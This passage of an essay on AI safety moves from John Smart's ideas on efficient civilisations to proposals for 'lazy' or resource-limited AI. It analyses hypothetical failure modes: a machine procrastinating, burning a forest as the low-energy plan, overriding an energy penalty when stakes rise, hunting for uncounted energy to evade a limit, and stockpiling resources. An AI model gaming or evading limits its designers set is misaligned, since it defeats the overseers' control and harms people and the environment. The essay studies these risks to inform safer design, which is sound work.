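The futurist John Smart predicts increasing efficiency but does not prescribe it as a duty. In a chapter of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, he argues that the most advanced systems in the universe use ever less space, time, energy and matter for each computation. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he extends this trend to alien civilisations, which he expects to move into smaller and denser regions until they end up somewhere like a black hole. On his account, civilisations that stayed in ordinary space would be rare failures.

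A civilisation that uses less energy per computation can still use more energy in total. If each computation took a millionth as much energy but the civilisation did a billion times as many, it would use a thousand times more. Smart's own evidence includes the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's figures for the energy that flows each second through a gram of various things, and later systems use more energy per gram. The figure is 2 ergs (a small unit of energy) for the Sun, 900 for plants, 500,000 for human society and about 100 billion for a 1990s computer chip.

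If civilisations did turn inward, they would leave most of the galaxy alone, which efficiency alone would not guarantee. But a dense computer can still use more matter, and Bennett and colleagues found that a civilisation has reason to gather as much as it can. Smart accepts that his models need to become much more quantifiable and predictive. In *The Goodness of the Universe*, Smart (2021) adds that networks of intelligence grow more ethical as they become more complex, but admits that there is little science to prove or disprove such beliefs. Even if he is right that advanced agents tend to become efficient, that would not show that they value efficiency for its own sake.

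### Making a machine lazy

If intelligence doesn't bring the kind of thrift people want, designers might build it in. The forum post *Laziness in AI* observes that no lazy person has ever tried to take over the world, and proposes that half of a machine's utility should depend on not working too hard in the next hour. A machine that rested would secure 50% of its utility by the end of the first hour, 75% by the end of the second and 87.5% by the end of the third.

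This might only lead the machine to procrastinate. Working hard in the first hour would cut its utility by half, but working hard in the tenth would cut it by only about 0.1%. If finishing a large project had a fixed value greater than that loss, the machine could wait and then start.

One commenter suggested counting the joules each plan would need. A machine whose goal was to see smiles might then speak kindly to people, because wiring up their facial muscles would take more energy. This works only when the harmful plan takes more energy than the harmless one. A machine that had to clear land with as little energy as possible might burn the forest, since striking a match takes less energy than felling trees. As the commenter noted, saving the machine's own energy is different from limiting its effect on other agents and the environment.

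Counting computation instead would favour simple plans, which people could follow more easily. Another commenter thought lazy designs were a good idea but raised three objections. Designers would still have to make sure that the machine had learned the goal they intended, the machine couldn't do anything very complex or clever, and a small chance of disaster would remain. For example, if each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the next of ten steps in building a bomb, the machine would finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average.

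A related idea is restraint, which means giving a machine goals that don't reward ever larger results. An example is finding one cure for a disease, as opposed to making as much money as possible. The boundary is hard to draw because a machine could have the modest goal of carrying out another machine's plan for making as much money as possible.

### Means, penalties and limits

A machine that saves resources only as a means to other goals will spend them whenever it gains more by doing so. Suppose it can carry out a small, medium or large version of a project. The versions use 5, 20 and 80 units of energy and are worth 10, 12 and 100 to the machine. If it has no other use for the energy, it will choose the large version. It will choose the small one only if each unit of energy is worth more than 1.2 to it elsewhere.

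A designer could subtract a penalty of 1.5 for each unit used, or forbid the machine to use more than 30 units.

| Design | Small | Medium | Large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy only as a means | 10 | 12 | 100 | Large |
| Penalty of 1.5 a unit | 2.5 | −18 | −20 | Small |
| Limit of 30 units | 10 | 12 | Forbidden | Medium |

If the large version became worth 200, the machine with the penalty would choose it too, for a score of 80. This is another case of Thorstad's rapid swamping. The limit would still hold, but the machine with the limit would have a reason to look for energy its designer forgot to count.

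If the stock of a resource is fixed, penalizing a machine for each unit it uses ranks its plans in the same way as rewarding it for each unit left over. But if the machine can get more, the reward, unlike the penalty, gives it a reason to stockpile energy it will never use, which worsens the problem of counting a resource's value twice.

Neither version protects the neighbours' lake if the machine can pump out the water and store it. People would want a powerful agent to count what it spoils or locks away as well as what it consumes. They would also want it to leave resources where others can use them, even if those others couldn't fight for them. But they wouldn't want it to be sparing with effort in general. A patient with pneumonia, for example, would want the doctor to give them enough penicillin even if that used up the supply.
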